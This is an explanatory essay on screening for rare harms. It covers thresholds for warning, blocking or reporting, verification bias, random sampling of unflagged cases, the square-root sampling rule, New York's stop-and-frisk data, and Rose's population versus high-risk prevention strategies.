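| Ask | 600 | 10 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Block | 900 | 100 | 10% | 23% |
| Report | 950 | 5,000 | 84% | 99% |

The last column is for choosing between responses. Blocking is better than doing nothing at a PPV of 10%, but asking already prevents most of the harm. Compared with asking, blocking prevents only 300 more points of harm in each real case and makes each false alarm 90 points worse, so it is better than asking only above a PPV of 90 / (300 + 90), or 23%.

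Given these values, a company that relies on the risk feature alone, with a PPV of 0.7%, should warn the user. If a second test is also positive, the PPV rises to 38%, which would justify blocking. If the company instead ran the second test on every case, a positive result would have a PPV of 8%, which would justify asking for approval. None of these flags comes close to justifying a report, such as referring a chatbot user to the police.

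More serious harms lower the thresholds, though not all by the same amount. If the harm were ten times as bad, blocking would be the better choice at a PPV of 3% instead of 23%. Reporting would still need a PPV of 91%, because it prevents little that blocking doesn't and badly hurts an innocent person.

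## Checking the cases that were not flagged

We know that 655 harms occur among the ordinary cases in the running example only because we set up the example that way. Someone who runs a real screen rarely knows this number. Reviewers spend their time on flagged cases, so nearly all the harms they know about are ones the screen caught.

### Verification bias

Suppose reviewers examined only the 50,000 flagged cases. They would find 345 harms and miss the 655 in the unflagged cases, so the screen's capture rate would appear to be 100% when it is really 34.5%. In practice, reviewers learn of some missed harms anyway, perhaps because a victim complains. If they learned of a tenth of the 655, the capture rate would appear to be 84%.

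Verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983, arises when a test's result affects who gets the slower check that would show whether the test was right. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors strongly recommend a biopsy to people with an abnormal scan, but a few of the others also have a biopsy.

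| | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a capture rate of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people in the second row had a biopsy. Begg and Greenes's correction applies the cancer rate among those biopsied in each row to everyone in that row, which gives the last column and a capture rate of 67 out of 117, or 57%. The false positive rate also falls, from 42% to 9%. After correction, the scan misses many cancers but seldom gives a false alarm, the reverse of what the uncorrected figures suggest.

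The correction assumes that people who had a biopsy were like the others in their row. Doctors probably had some reason, such as symptoms, to biopsy 40 people with normal scans. If so, cancer was less common among the other 360, and the corrected capture rate is too low.

The PPV is much less prone to bias. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that it stays unbiased as long as the test result alone decides who gets the slower check. An organisation that checks only the cases it flags can therefore know its PPV precisely without knowing its capture rate.

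Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

Checking the unflagged cases with a weaker method can still miss harms. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had an angiogram, the reference test. The researchers assumed the other 74 had no clot because no sign of one appeared later, so they would have counted a small clot that dissolved by itself as a correct negative. Treating every case without a complaint as harmless likewise misses harms that nobody reported.

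### A random sample of ordinary cases

We can estimate how many harms the screening misses by checking a random sample of ordinary cases as carefully as the flagged ones. If we check 3,000 of the 950,000 ordinary cases, each one represents about 317. Finding two harms in the sample would suggest about 633 among all ordinary cases. Adding the 345 harms found among flagged cases would bring the total to about 978, for a capture rate of about 35%.

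That is very close to the truth, but we would need some luck to get it. The ordinary cases include 655 harms, so a sample of 3,000 contains two on average, but the number varies a lot between samples.

| Harms found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated harms among ordinary cases | Estimated capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 26% | 317 | 52% |
| 2 | 27% | 633 | 35% |
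| 3 | 19% | 950 | 27% |
| 4 | 10% | 1,267 | 21% |

About one sample in eight contains no harms. If the rate of harm is p, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after such a sample we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 cases the limit is 0.1%. At that rate there would be 950 harms among the 950,000 ordinary cases, and the capture rate could be as low as 27%.

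Cronin and Vickers show that such estimates can depend heavily on a few missed cases. If the biopsies in their example had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected capture rate would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. They found the same problem in a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. Of the 435 people in the study, 122 had the reference examination. The study reported a corrected capture rate of 100% because none of these examinations found a missed case. Finding one would have lowered the rate to 70%.

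The capture rate in a heart-scan study that they reanalysed was much less sensitive to the number of missed cases. The study had found 32, and the capture rate would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40. The study was also much larger, with 14,273 patients, but a large sample is not enough on its own. In a simulation of 5,000 people, of whom only 10% had the reference test, the corrected AUC was about as uncertain as it would be in a study of 100 people who all had the test.

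The precision of the estimate depends mainly on k, the number of harms found in the sample, because the typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate. To be 95% confident of getting within 50% of the true number of ordinary harms, we need to find about 15 of them, which takes 22,000 checks in the running example. Getting within 20% with the same confidence takes about 96 harms and 139,000 checks, or 11,600 hours of work at five minutes per check.

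Few organisations would pay for that at once, but they could combine smaller samples over time. Checking 3,000 ordinary cases every month would find about 25 harms in a year, enough to estimate the yearly total to within about 40%. The monthly samples would be less useful for detecting a change from one month to the next.

### Prevalence estimates and classifier errors

Facebook and YouTube use random samples of views to estimate how often people encounter rule-breaking content. The number of posts they remove can't show this, because it may fall either when users post less of this content or when the filters miss more of it. Since the platforms sample views rather than posts, a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. A platform can therefore lower its estimate by removing widely shared posts quickly, even if it leaves thousands of obscure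 ones online.

It is tempting to save the reviewers' time by running a classifier over everything and correcting its count for known errors. If the classifier flags a share q of all cases, and we know its capture rate c and false positive rate f, then

base rate = (q − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a test catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of cases are harmful, the test flags 1.089% of all cases, and putting these numbers into the formula returns the correct base rate of 0.1%. But if we had measured the false positive rate as 0.9%, we would estimate a base rate of 0.21%, more than double the true one. If we had measured it as 1.1%, the estimate would be below zero. When a harm is rare, nearly all the flags are false, so even a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate by more than the true base rate.

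A sturdier method is to have reviewers check a random sample of the flags and another of the unflagged cases. The first sample gives the PPV and the second gives the number of misses, from which the capture rate follows. Then

true count = flagged count × PPV / capture rate

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) apply this kind of correction to a collection of AI incident reports. Three language models sorted 6,639 reports into 20 categories, such as attacks that override a system's instructions. When a person checked the labels, the share that were correct ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst, which covers attacks on databases that store text as lists of numbers. If the models also found only half of the reports that belonged in that category, 100 labels would include 13 correct ones and imply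 a true count of 26.

Low precision by itself lowers the corrected count, which rises only if the capture rate is lower than the precision, yet Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. Their figures for reports of harm caused by AI are even weaker than those for security flaws. For 16 of the 20 categories, they had no direct measurement of the capture rate and assumed it was about 1%, which multiplies the count by about 100. They give wide ranges for these results, but the estimates mostly reflect the assumption. This kind of correction also can't recover incidents that nobody reported.

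Human reviewers make mistakes too, and their mistakes also matter more when harms are rare. In a sample of 139,000 ordinary cases, a reviewer who mistakes one harmless case in 1,000 for a harmful one would report about 139 false harms alongside the 96 real ones. A second person can check those 235 cases without much work.

### The square-root rule

Random sampling uses checks that reviewers could have spent on flagged cases, where each check is ten times as likely to find a harm. Reviewers could instead check everyone in proportion to their risk, so that a flagged case gets ten times as many checks as an ordinary one. Under certain conditions, however, this is no better than checking at random, as the computational biologist William Press showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009).

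He imagined a search for one wrongdoer in a large population. Each person i has a known probability p_i of being the wrongdoer, and each check falls on person i with probability q_i. The searchers keep no record of whom they have checked, so they may stop the same innocent person repeatedly, as happens to travellers who pass through many airports.

If the wrongdoer is person i, it takes 1/q_i checks on average to reach that person, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. We don't know who the wrongdoer is, so we weight each possibility by its probability:

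expected checks = sum of p_i / q_i over all people

With random checks among N people, every q_i is 1/N, and the sum is N. If we check in proportion to risk, q_i equals p_i, so every term is 1 and the sum is again N, which means the two strategies take equally long.

To find the best one, we minimise the sum while requiring the q_i to add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little checking from one person to another must not change the sum. A small increase in q_i reduces the expected number of checks at a rate of p_i/q_i², so this ratio must be the same for everyone, and q_i must be proportional to the square root of p_i. The expected number of checks is then the square of the sum of all the √p_i, as Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* shows in a longer derivation. Press, interviewed by Scientific American for *Face Value*, gave the example of a traveller nine times as likely as average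 to be a terrorist, who should get three times as many screenings.

In the running example, a flagged case has ten times the risk of an ordinary one, so it should get √10, or about 3.2, times as many checks. The table shows how long it takes to find one particular harm. The last column is the average of the two middle columns, weighted by the chance that the harm is among the flagged cases (34.5%) or the ordinary ones (65.5%).

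| Strategy | Share of checks on flagged cases | Expected checks if the harm is flagged | Expected checks if it is ordinary | Expected checks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Square root of risk | 14% | 350,000 | 1,108,000 | 847,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 34.5% | 145,000 | 1,450,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged cases only | 100% | 50,000 | never found | no limit |

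Checking people in proportion to their risk finds flagged harms much sooner, but it uses so many checks on innocent flagged people that ordinary harms take almost 50% longer to find. These effects cancel exactly, so on average this method needs as many checks as checking everyone equally. The square-root rule needs 15% fewer.

If a check recognises a harmful case only with probability s_i, the best q_i is proportional to √(p_i/s_i), so cases in which harm is harder to recognise should get more checks. If reviewers notice harm in ordinary cases only a quarter as often as in flagged ones, a flagged case should get about 1.6 times as many checks as an ordinary one, instead of 3.2. An extra check on someone whose guilt is easy to see adds little, because an earlier check would probably have found it, though Press admits that this result seems counterintuitive.

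The standard rule for estimating a rate also uses a square root. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a survey among groups so that the estimate of the total is as precise as possible. The number of cases sampled from each group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of what is being measured. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is almost exactly √p when the harm is rare. So each flagged case should again be 3.2 times as likely to be sampled as an unflagged one, and 14% of the checks should go to the flagged group.

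For a given number of checks, Neyman's rule reduces the variance of the estimate by 15% compared with sampling at random, while sampling in proportion to risk doesn't reduce it at all. If reviewers already check every flagged case, they know how many harms that group contains, so the whole sample should come from the ordinary cases.

### When the riskiest cases should go first

The square-root rule applies only when searchers forget whom they have checked. If they kept a list, they could check the flagged cases first and then the ordinary ones, without checking anyone twice. In the running example, finding a given harm this way takes about 353,000 checks on average, less than half as many as with the square-root rule. Even checking people in random order without repeats would take 500,000, which is still fewer than the square-root rule needs.

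The best way to divide the checks also depends on the aim. Suppose we can do 50,000 checks, never check the same case twice, and want to stop as many harms as possible. Checking the flagged group would find all 345 of its harms. Dividing the checks according to the square-root rule would find about 79, and choosing cases at random would find 50.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng's main objection, in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012), is that Press's square-root rule minimises the number of checks needed to catch someone who keeps coming back, but a suicide bomber boards only one plane. Screening should therefore maximise the chance of stopping him that day. In Meng's example, one of 880 passengers is a terrorist, and there are enough staff to search 220. Forty passengers each have a 1% chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a chance of 1 in 400, and the other 640 each have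 a chance of 1 in 6,400. If staff choose at random, the terrorist escapes 75% of the time. The square-root rule reduces this to 34%, and searching the 220 riskiest passengers reduces it to 15%.

Meng also considered a wrongdoer who must get past many rounds of checks. As the number of rounds grows, the strategy that leaves the smallest chance of escape approaches checking everyone equally. In his example, the safest passengers are searched one time in eight under the square-root rule and one time in four under random selection. After 20 rounds, the chance that a wrongdoer has escaped every search is about 0.7% under the square-root rule and 0.3% under random selection. So even for repeated searches, the square-root rule is best only if we care about the average time to detection.

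*Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), a UT Austin press release about a later article by Press, used his result to support the broader claim that profiling does no better than uniform random sampling. That is true when people are checked in strict proportion to their risk and nobody remembers the earlier checks, but not for a single search with good information about risk. Meng noted that there are many other grounds for objecting to ethnic profiling. Also, nobody at an airport has anything like the exact probabilities that he and Press assumed.

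The right choice therefore depends on the kind of harm we expect. Press's measure suits repeated offenses quite well, such as a smuggler who crosses the border every week or an account that sends fraudulent messages every day. Each crossing or message does some damage, but it also gives us another chance to catch the offender. If we expect a single catastrophic act, it is better to search the riskiest cases first.

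An organisation usually wants to both stop harms and measure them. If it moved 5,000 of its 50,000 checks from flagged cases to random ordinary ones, it would find about 31 fewer harms (9%). The random checks would find about three harms in each round, which is too few to estimate the capture rate precisely at first, but after ten rounds they would have found about 34.

### Stop-and-frisk in New York

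New York's police stops provide an unusually large body of evidence on searching the riskiest cases first. Officers could stop pedestrians they suspected of a crime and frisk those they suspected of carrying a weapon. Dunn (2014), writing for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), reports that officers recorded 97,296 stops in 2002 and 685,724 in 2011, while the number of guns they recovered changed only modestly. In 2012 they made 372,060 more stops than in 2003 and recovered 96 more guns. The police later cut back sharply on stops, and NYCLU (2019) counted 11,629 reported stops in 2017.

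Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice*, analysed three million stops over five years, concentrating on those in which the officer suspected that someone was carrying an illegal weapon. They used what was known before each stop to estimate the chance of finding a weapon. If officers had made only the 6% of stops with the highest chances, they would still have recovered most of the weapons and would have reduced racial disparities. Simple rules that an officer could apply on the street did almost as well as the statistical model.

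By the share formula, a group of 6% can account for most of the weapons only if its relative risk is at least 16, far higher than the ratio for any of the heart-risk calculators. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports 10,885 illegal weapons in 325,800 frisks and searches of people suspected of carrying one, or 3.3%. The shortcut formula for PPV suggests that if 6% of these stops had yielded half of the weapons, more than a quarter of the stops in that 6% would have turned up a weapon.

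Other analyses are less encouraging. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, studied 2.2 million stops for every kind of suspected crime and found that 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), an earlier version of the same work, estimated that even the riskiest pedestrians had a weapon only about 10% of the time. If that estimate is right, the riskiest 6% of all stops could account for no more than about a third of the weapons. The two groups of researchers used different stops and different models, so neither result refutes the other, but the exact figure of 6% probably deserves less confidence than the general finding.

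All of these studies suffer from verification bias. The police know whether someone had a weapon only if they searched that person, and they frisked a little over half of the people they stopped. Jung and his co-authors had to estimate the risk for everyone else from the people who had been frisked. They found that officers frisked white pedestrians about 15 percentage points less often than Black or Hispanic pedestrians with the same estimated risk. They also calculated how much this result could change if the estimates were wrong. Large disparities remained even when the estimated and true risks differed by an average of half the 1.7% base rate.

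No statistical method can supply data on people whom officers never stopped. Goel and colleagues report that 6% of stops would recover most of the weapons, meaning most of those the police found. Those stops would recover a much smaller share of all weapons on the street, and only random searches, which the US Constitution doesn't allow, could measure that share.

Counting recovered weapons also leaves out deterrence. Defenders of the policy argued that frequent stops discouraged people from carrying guns. If that is right, stopping far fewer people might lead more people to carry guns, and a replay of old records wouldn't show that increase.

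### When people adapt to the screen

People who intend to do harm can find out what a screen looks for and avoid it, whereas testing for high cholesterol doesn't make it less common among heart patients.

Suppose the people behind half of the 345 harmful flagged cases in the running example learn to get rid of the risk feature and carry on as before. There are still 1,000 harms, but the screen now captures only about 17% of them, and the feature's relative risk falls from 10 to about 4. Reviewers still have to check the same 49,655 harmless flagged cases, because innocent people have no reason to hide anything. If the organisation counts only the harms it finds, its count will halve, and a manager might well conclude that the screen was deterring people.

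In *Against Prediction* (2006), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt described how concentrating checks on one group makes it safer for everyone else to break the rules. Whether total harm falls depends on how strongly each group responds. In the running example, if more checks reduced the flagged group's harms by 10%, they would prevent about 35 harms. A rise of just over 5% among the ordinary cases, caused by having fewer checks there, would cancel that out. Harcourt argued that profiling can increase crime overall if the profiled group responds less to enforcement than everyone else does. Someone with few legal ways to make a living, for example, may be hard to deter.

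It is difficult to measure whether people respond this way in a particular case. Much depends on how hard the feature is to avoid. Anyone can buy a return ticket instead of a one-way ticket, so one-way tickets would soon stop being a useful sign if security staff were known to rely on them. Someone who needs a large amount of a particular chemical to make a bomb would find it harder to avoid buying that much. People can't change their age, but a gang can avoid a flag based on age by recruiting someone younger.

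Keeping the feature secret helps for a while, but if a screen always flags the same people, an attacker can make a harmless trial run to find out whether it flags him. A group can send several members through and then give the real task to one who wasn't stopped. Meng mentions this gaming as a weakness of any strategy that doesn't treat everyone alike, including the one that looked best in his own calculation.

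Random checks limit the advantage of getting past the screen, because they leave nobody with a zero chance of being caught. Suppose someone gains G from a harmful act if it succeeds and loses P if a check catches it. With a probability q of being checked, the act stops being worthwhile when

q × P > (1 − q) × G

If reviewers check 2% of ordinary cases, the penalty has to be more than 49 times the gain to deter abuse. Losing an account that took years to build might be enough to deter a petty fraudster. A person who repeats the act faces the same risk each time and has an even chance of being caught within 35 attempts. For an attacker who needs to succeed only once and doesn't care what happens afterwards, a random check has only a 2% chance of stopping the attack.

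A random sample can also reveal that people have adapted, but again it has to be very large. In the example above, the rate of harm among ordinary cases rises from 0.069% to 0.087%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, reviewers would need to check about 370,000 ordinary cases before the change and the same number after it. They may learn more quickly by reading the few harmful cases they find. If three of those cases use the same trick to avoid the risk feature, reviewers can't estimate precisely how common the trick is, but they can see what the screen is missing.

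## Lowering everyone's risk instead of finding the riskiest

In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) compared two approaches to prevention. What he called the high-risk strategy targets only the riskiest cases, while a population strategy lowers the risk of every case a little and doesn't require identifying the dangerous ones.

In the running example, a treatment that halves the risk of the 50,000 flagged cases prevents about 172 of the 1,000 harms. Cutting the risk of all one million cases by 17% prevents about the same number, roughly 60 among flagged cases and 113 among ordinary cases, which don't receive the treatment.

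In general, the two strategies prevent equally many harms when

cut in everyone's risk = capture rate × share of flagged harms prevented

The flagged cases account for 34.5% of all harms, so a treatment that prevents half of those harms would reduce the total by about 17%. Cutting everyone's risk by 17% would do the same. Even if the treatment prevented every harm among the flagged cases, a 34.5% cut in everyone's risk would match it.

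### Shifting a whole distribution

For many risk factors, each extra unit multiplies the risk of disease by about the same amount, a pattern that *The pseudo-high-risk prevention strategy* calls log-linear. Suppose the risk doubles with every extra 20 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) of blood pressure. Lowering everyone's blood pressure by 5 mmHg then divides each person's risk by the fourth root of two (about 1.19), a 16% cut whether their blood pressure is high or low.

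Rose similarly estimated from the Framingham heart study that lowering the whole distribution of blood pressure by 10 mmHg would reduce the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

Rose also thought that doctors who looked for causes by comparing individuals could miss what made a disease common in a whole population. Blood pressure varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, but the whole London distribution was higher. Genes might explain most of the differences within each group but almost none of the difference between them. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing individuals would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Screens have the same limitation because they rely on features that vary between cases, so they can't flag a cause that all cases share.

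### Salt, polypills and falling heart deaths

Finland comes closest to the shift that Rose imagined. According to *Sodium*, a review for the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations, Finns cut their salt intake by 40% between the 1970s and 2002, and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) fell by 10 to 20 mmHg. They also ate less saturated fat and more fruit and vegetables, so the drop in blood pressure wasn't all due to eating less salt. Coronary deaths fell by 63% from 1982 to 1997. *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality* (Ahmadi and Lanphear, 2022) cites a study that attributes 53% of that fall to changes in risk factors and 26% to medical treatment.

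In a Chinese trial, researchers randomly assigned 600 villages either to keep using ordinary salt or to switch to a substitute that was one-quarter potassium chloride, and followed about 35 people in each village for almost five years. In the villages that switched, systolic blood pressure averaged 3.3 mmHg lower and 12% fewer people died. People there took in less sodium but also more potassium, which itself lowers blood pressure, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from cutting sodium. *Blood pressure management to prevent recurrent stroke* gives the stroke rates as 29.1 per 1,000 people a year with the substitute and 33.7 without it, which works out to one stroke prevented for about every 220 people who used the substitute for a year.

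However, about 73% of the villagers in the trial had already had a stroke, so it tested a population measure on a high-risk group. The benefit per person would be smaller in the general population, partly because strokes are rarer. Another reason is that blood pressure varies less with salt intake in people without hypertension. *The Effects of a Community-Based Sodium Reduction Program in Rural China* reports that a given difference in salt intake is associated with a blood pressure difference of 5.4 mmHg in people with hypertension and 2.4 mmHg in everyone else.

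The polypill combines several drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol in one tablet, and its inventors proposed offering it to everyone above a certain age. In *Randomized Polypill Crossover Trial in People Aged 50 and Over*, Wald, Morris and Wald (2012) gave 86 people without cardiovascular disease the pill for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. Systolic pressure was 17.9 mmHg lower on the pill, but the trial was far too short and small to show whether the pill prevents heart attacks.

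PolyIran, a trial of 6,838 Iranians aged 40 to 75, counted major cardiovascular events. *The polypill in cardiovascular prevention* reports that over five years 5.9% of people offered a polypill had such an event, compared with 8.8% of those who received only minimal care, mainly advice on healthy living, so about one event was prevented for every 34 people offered the pill. Total deaths were only 7% lower, a difference that chance could explain. The trial shows that a polypill is much better than advice, but not whether giving it to everyone is better than a well-run programme that selects people by risk.

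It is debatable whether the polypill belongs to the population strategy. Chiolero and co-authors class it as a special case of the high-risk strategy because it selects people by age and leaves the causes of disease in place.

The evidence for whole countries comes mostly from models. Ahmadi and Lanphear combined 22 studies of falling coronary deaths and credited 48% of the decline to the population strategy and 42% to clinical care. The population strategy's share ranged from 19% in Barbados to 73% in Iceland. All 22 studies used the same model, which counts a recorded fall in smoking or cholesterol as a success for the population strategy whether or not any programme caused it.

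The split also depends on the choice of model. One of the 22 studies, covering England and Wales from 2000 to 2007, attributed 34% of the decline to risk factors and 52% to treatment. *Reduced blood pressure and cholesterol are main factors in fall in deaths* (Mayor, 2015) describes another model of England in the same years, which attributed almost two-thirds of the decline to lower blood pressure and cholesterol alone. The second model probably included reductions achieved with preventive drugs. The 48% and 42% figures are therefore too close, and too dependent on definitions, to show which strategy saved more lives.

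### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

Rose described a "prevention paradox", in which a measure brings large benefits to a community but offers little to each person who takes part. In the running example, cutting everyone's risk by 17% prevents 172 harms but lowers an ordinary case's risk only from one in 1,450 to about one in 1,750.

*Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) gives a more extreme example. If each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of dying from a disease, halving that chance prevents 30 deaths. Each person gains about as much safety as they would by skipping one average car trip.

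Rose thought it was hard to persuade people to take preventive measures because their health next year will probably be much the same whether or not they follow the advice. Doctors also lose heart when only 5 or 10% of smokers quit. The high-risk strategy makes persuasion easier. Rose and his colleagues screened about 20,000 London civil servants, identified some 1,500 smokers with other signs of high risk, and counselled half of them. He called the results excellent and attributed them to the men knowing they had a special reason to stop. For everyone else, he expected more from changing what is socially normal than from promising better health.

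Other writers use the term "prevention paradox" for the fact that most cases can arise among people at low risk. For instance, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues say in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening* that the paradox applies to dementia because most future cases will come from people at normal risk.

The two meanings often go together, but they don't have to. If everyone had the same small risk, no cases would come from a low-risk group, but a slight cut in that risk would offer each person very little. The polypill may be an exception of the other kind, in which the average benefit is not small. *The Polypill* reports its inventors' claim that a third of people who took it from the age of 55 would gain about 11 years free of heart attacks and strokes, an average of almost four years for everyone who took it.

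### Targeting by overall risk

Rose had compared the population strategy with treating people whose cholesterol was high. Doctors have since moved to choosing patients by their overall risk, and Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, argue that this makes targeting far more effective. They used a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults to estimate how many coronary deaths three strategies would prevent over ten years:

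| Strategy | Share of adults treated | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | 100% | 5,160 |
| Statins for people with high cholesterol | 11.1% | 15,500 |
| Statins for people at high overall risk | 12.9% | 35,800 |

Two-thirds of the people in the last group did not have high cholesterol. At the other end of the scale, more than half of adults had a ten-year risk of coronary death below 0.1%. They accounted for only 0.5% of the deaths, so lowering their risk could save very few people.

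A weakness of the comparison is that it assumes everyone takes the drugs in both statin strategies. Manuel and colleagues calculated that the third strategy would do no better than the first if only 16% of the intended patients took their statins. Even 16% may be hard to reach. Ahmadi and Lanphear cite a Scottish study in which doctors had missed about half of the people with high blood pressure, almost half of those they found went untreated, and treatment failed to control it in about half of the rest, so only about one in eight had their blood pressure under control. These figures are not for statins, but they show how far a programme's results can fall short of its guideline.

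The size of the cholesterol cut, 2%, matters even more. Manuel and colleagues chose it because it matched the average fall over ten years in an international study of 21 countries. Jackson, Lynch and Harper (2006), in *Preventing coronary heart disease*, estimate that it would reduce coronary deaths by 2.7%. If larger cuts reduce deaths proportionally, lowering everyone's cholesterol by about 14% would prevent as many deaths as statins would if everyone at high risk took them as prescribed. If only half of them took the drugs, a cut of about 7% would be enough.

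Emberson and colleagues found that cutting everyone's cholesterol and blood pressure by 10% would do more good than statins, but researchers dispute whether a country can achieve such a cut. Manuel and colleagues considered it optimistic and objected that the analysis left out people who already had heart disease, who account for 35% of the predicted deaths in Canada. Rod Jackson, in a debate published by the New Zealand journal BPJ, also doubted that the rest of the population could lower its risk by about another 20%, because most of the easy gains had already been made.

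Manuel and colleagues deliberately did not say which strategy is better. They argue convincingly that overall risk is a better guide than cholesterol alone. Their much larger figure for targeted treatment is weaker evidence against Rose, because they compared a drug that everyone takes with a very modest change in diet.

### Inequality

Frohlich and Potvin objected in *The inequality paradox* (2008) that population measures may help the well-off most, since people with more money and education find it easier to act on health advice. Suppose the risk is 2% for poor people and 1% for rich people, and a campaign cuts it by 10% for the poor and 30% for the rich. The risks fall to 1.8% and 0.7%. Both groups are safer, but poor people now have about 2.6 times the risk of rich people, up from twice.

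McLaren and colleagues replied in 2010 that the population strategy need not have this effect. The effect depends on whether a measure asks people to change their behaviour or changes the conditions they live in. A leaflet about salt helps those who read it and can afford to cook differently, while a bread recipe with less salt helps everyone who buys the bread. If both groups' risks fell by 20%, to 1.6% and 0.8%, the ratio of the risks would stay at two and the gap would shrink.

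The high-risk strategy has the same problem. Rose noted that the people who turn up for screening are often those least at risk. According to Medical Xpress' *Falls in blood pressure and cholesterol have saved 20,000+ lives in England* (2015), statins had their greatest impact among the most affluent people in England between 2000 and 2007, and the researchers thought the drugs had helped to maintain health inequalities. So inequality is a reason to prefer measures that require little effort from people, under either strategy.

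### Burdens on people who gain nothing

A 17% cut in everyone's risk changes the outcome in only 172 of the million cases in the running example. In medicine, the other 999,828 people would have put up with the measure without any change in their outcome. Nobody can identify the 172 in advance, so one can argue that the lower risk makes the measure worthwhile for everyone. That argument works for slightly less salty bread but is weaker for a daily pill. Critics of the polypill have objected to its side effects and to turning a whole society into patients.

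Small risks can easily cancel small benefits. The population measure prevents one harm per 5,800 cases, so it does more harm than good if it causes an equally bad harm in more than one case in 5,800. The treatment for flagged cases prevents one harm per 290, so its side effects can be 20 times as common before they outweigh its benefit. Rose gave the example of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people in a trial than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year.

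For this reason he distinguished between removing an unnatural exposure, such as tobacco smoke or polluted air, and adding something new, such as a drug or a vaccine. He was willing to presume that the first was safe but wanted good evidence for the second. The distinction is a useful guide to who has to prove what, though an addition can be well worth making, as vaccines have been.

### The duty to rescue people in danger

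Population measures also compete for money with treatment for people already in danger. Many people feel they must save an identified person even when the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere. Philosophers call this the rule of rescue, and Kelleher defends prevention against it.

One argument for rescue is that each healthy person gives up little. Tony Hope, a medical ethicist, answered it with a story about a trapped miner. Each member of a rescue party of 100 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The work becomes safer as more people join, and in a party of 100,000 the chance is 1 in 10,000. Every rescuer would prefer the larger party, yet about ten of them would die to save one miner. Kelleher finds the comparison imperfect because the rescuers take on a new risk, while people who go without prevention keep a risk they already had.

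The philosopher Norman Daniels argues that people facing a concentrated risk have a stronger claim to help than people who share the same total risk. Suppose five tablets can either save Alice, who will otherwise die, or protect five people who each have a one-in-five chance of dying. Either choice prevents one expected death, and Daniels would save Alice. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler disagree, arguing that whoever later dies for lack of prevention will be just as real as the patient in front of us.

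Kelleher accepts that Alice has the stronger claim but doubts that it should decide the matter. He imagines two automated firing squads. One is about to shoot the only person in front of it, and the other will shoot one of 1,000 people, chosen at random. If we can stop only one, he sees no reason why it has to be the first. He admits that his view rests largely on this intuition. Hope, Daniels, Brock, Wikler and Kelleher all favour prevention when it saves more lives, and they differ mainly over ties. In the running example, the two strategies tie, because each prevents 172 harms. Daniels would presumably help the flagged cases, and Kelleher would allow either choice.

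Another argument is that healthy people can reduce a tiny risk themselves, for example by eating better, while a dying patient can't. Kelleher replies that many patients could once have done the same. Because of the prevention paradox, it may be reasonable for a person not to try to reduce such a small risk.

John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, thinks the conflict is real and will not go away. He recalls an epidemiologist who had just given a talk in praise of population strategies, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway and asked why the police didn't go after reckless young men instead. John thinks people react like this because they care about both protecting those in the greatest danger and doing the most good overall, which sometimes conflict, and not simply because they are bad at arithmetic.

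### Choosing between the strategies and combining them

The high-risk strategy does better when risk is more concentrated. With 5% of cases flagged and a relative risk of 2, a 5% cut in everyone's risk prevents as many harms as halving the risk of the flagged cases. With a relative risk of 100, everyone's risk would have to be cut by 42% to prevent as many. Phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disorder, is an extreme case of concentrated risk. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* gives it as a success for targeting, because screening newborns finds the few babies who need a special diet, and there would be no point in putting the others on it.

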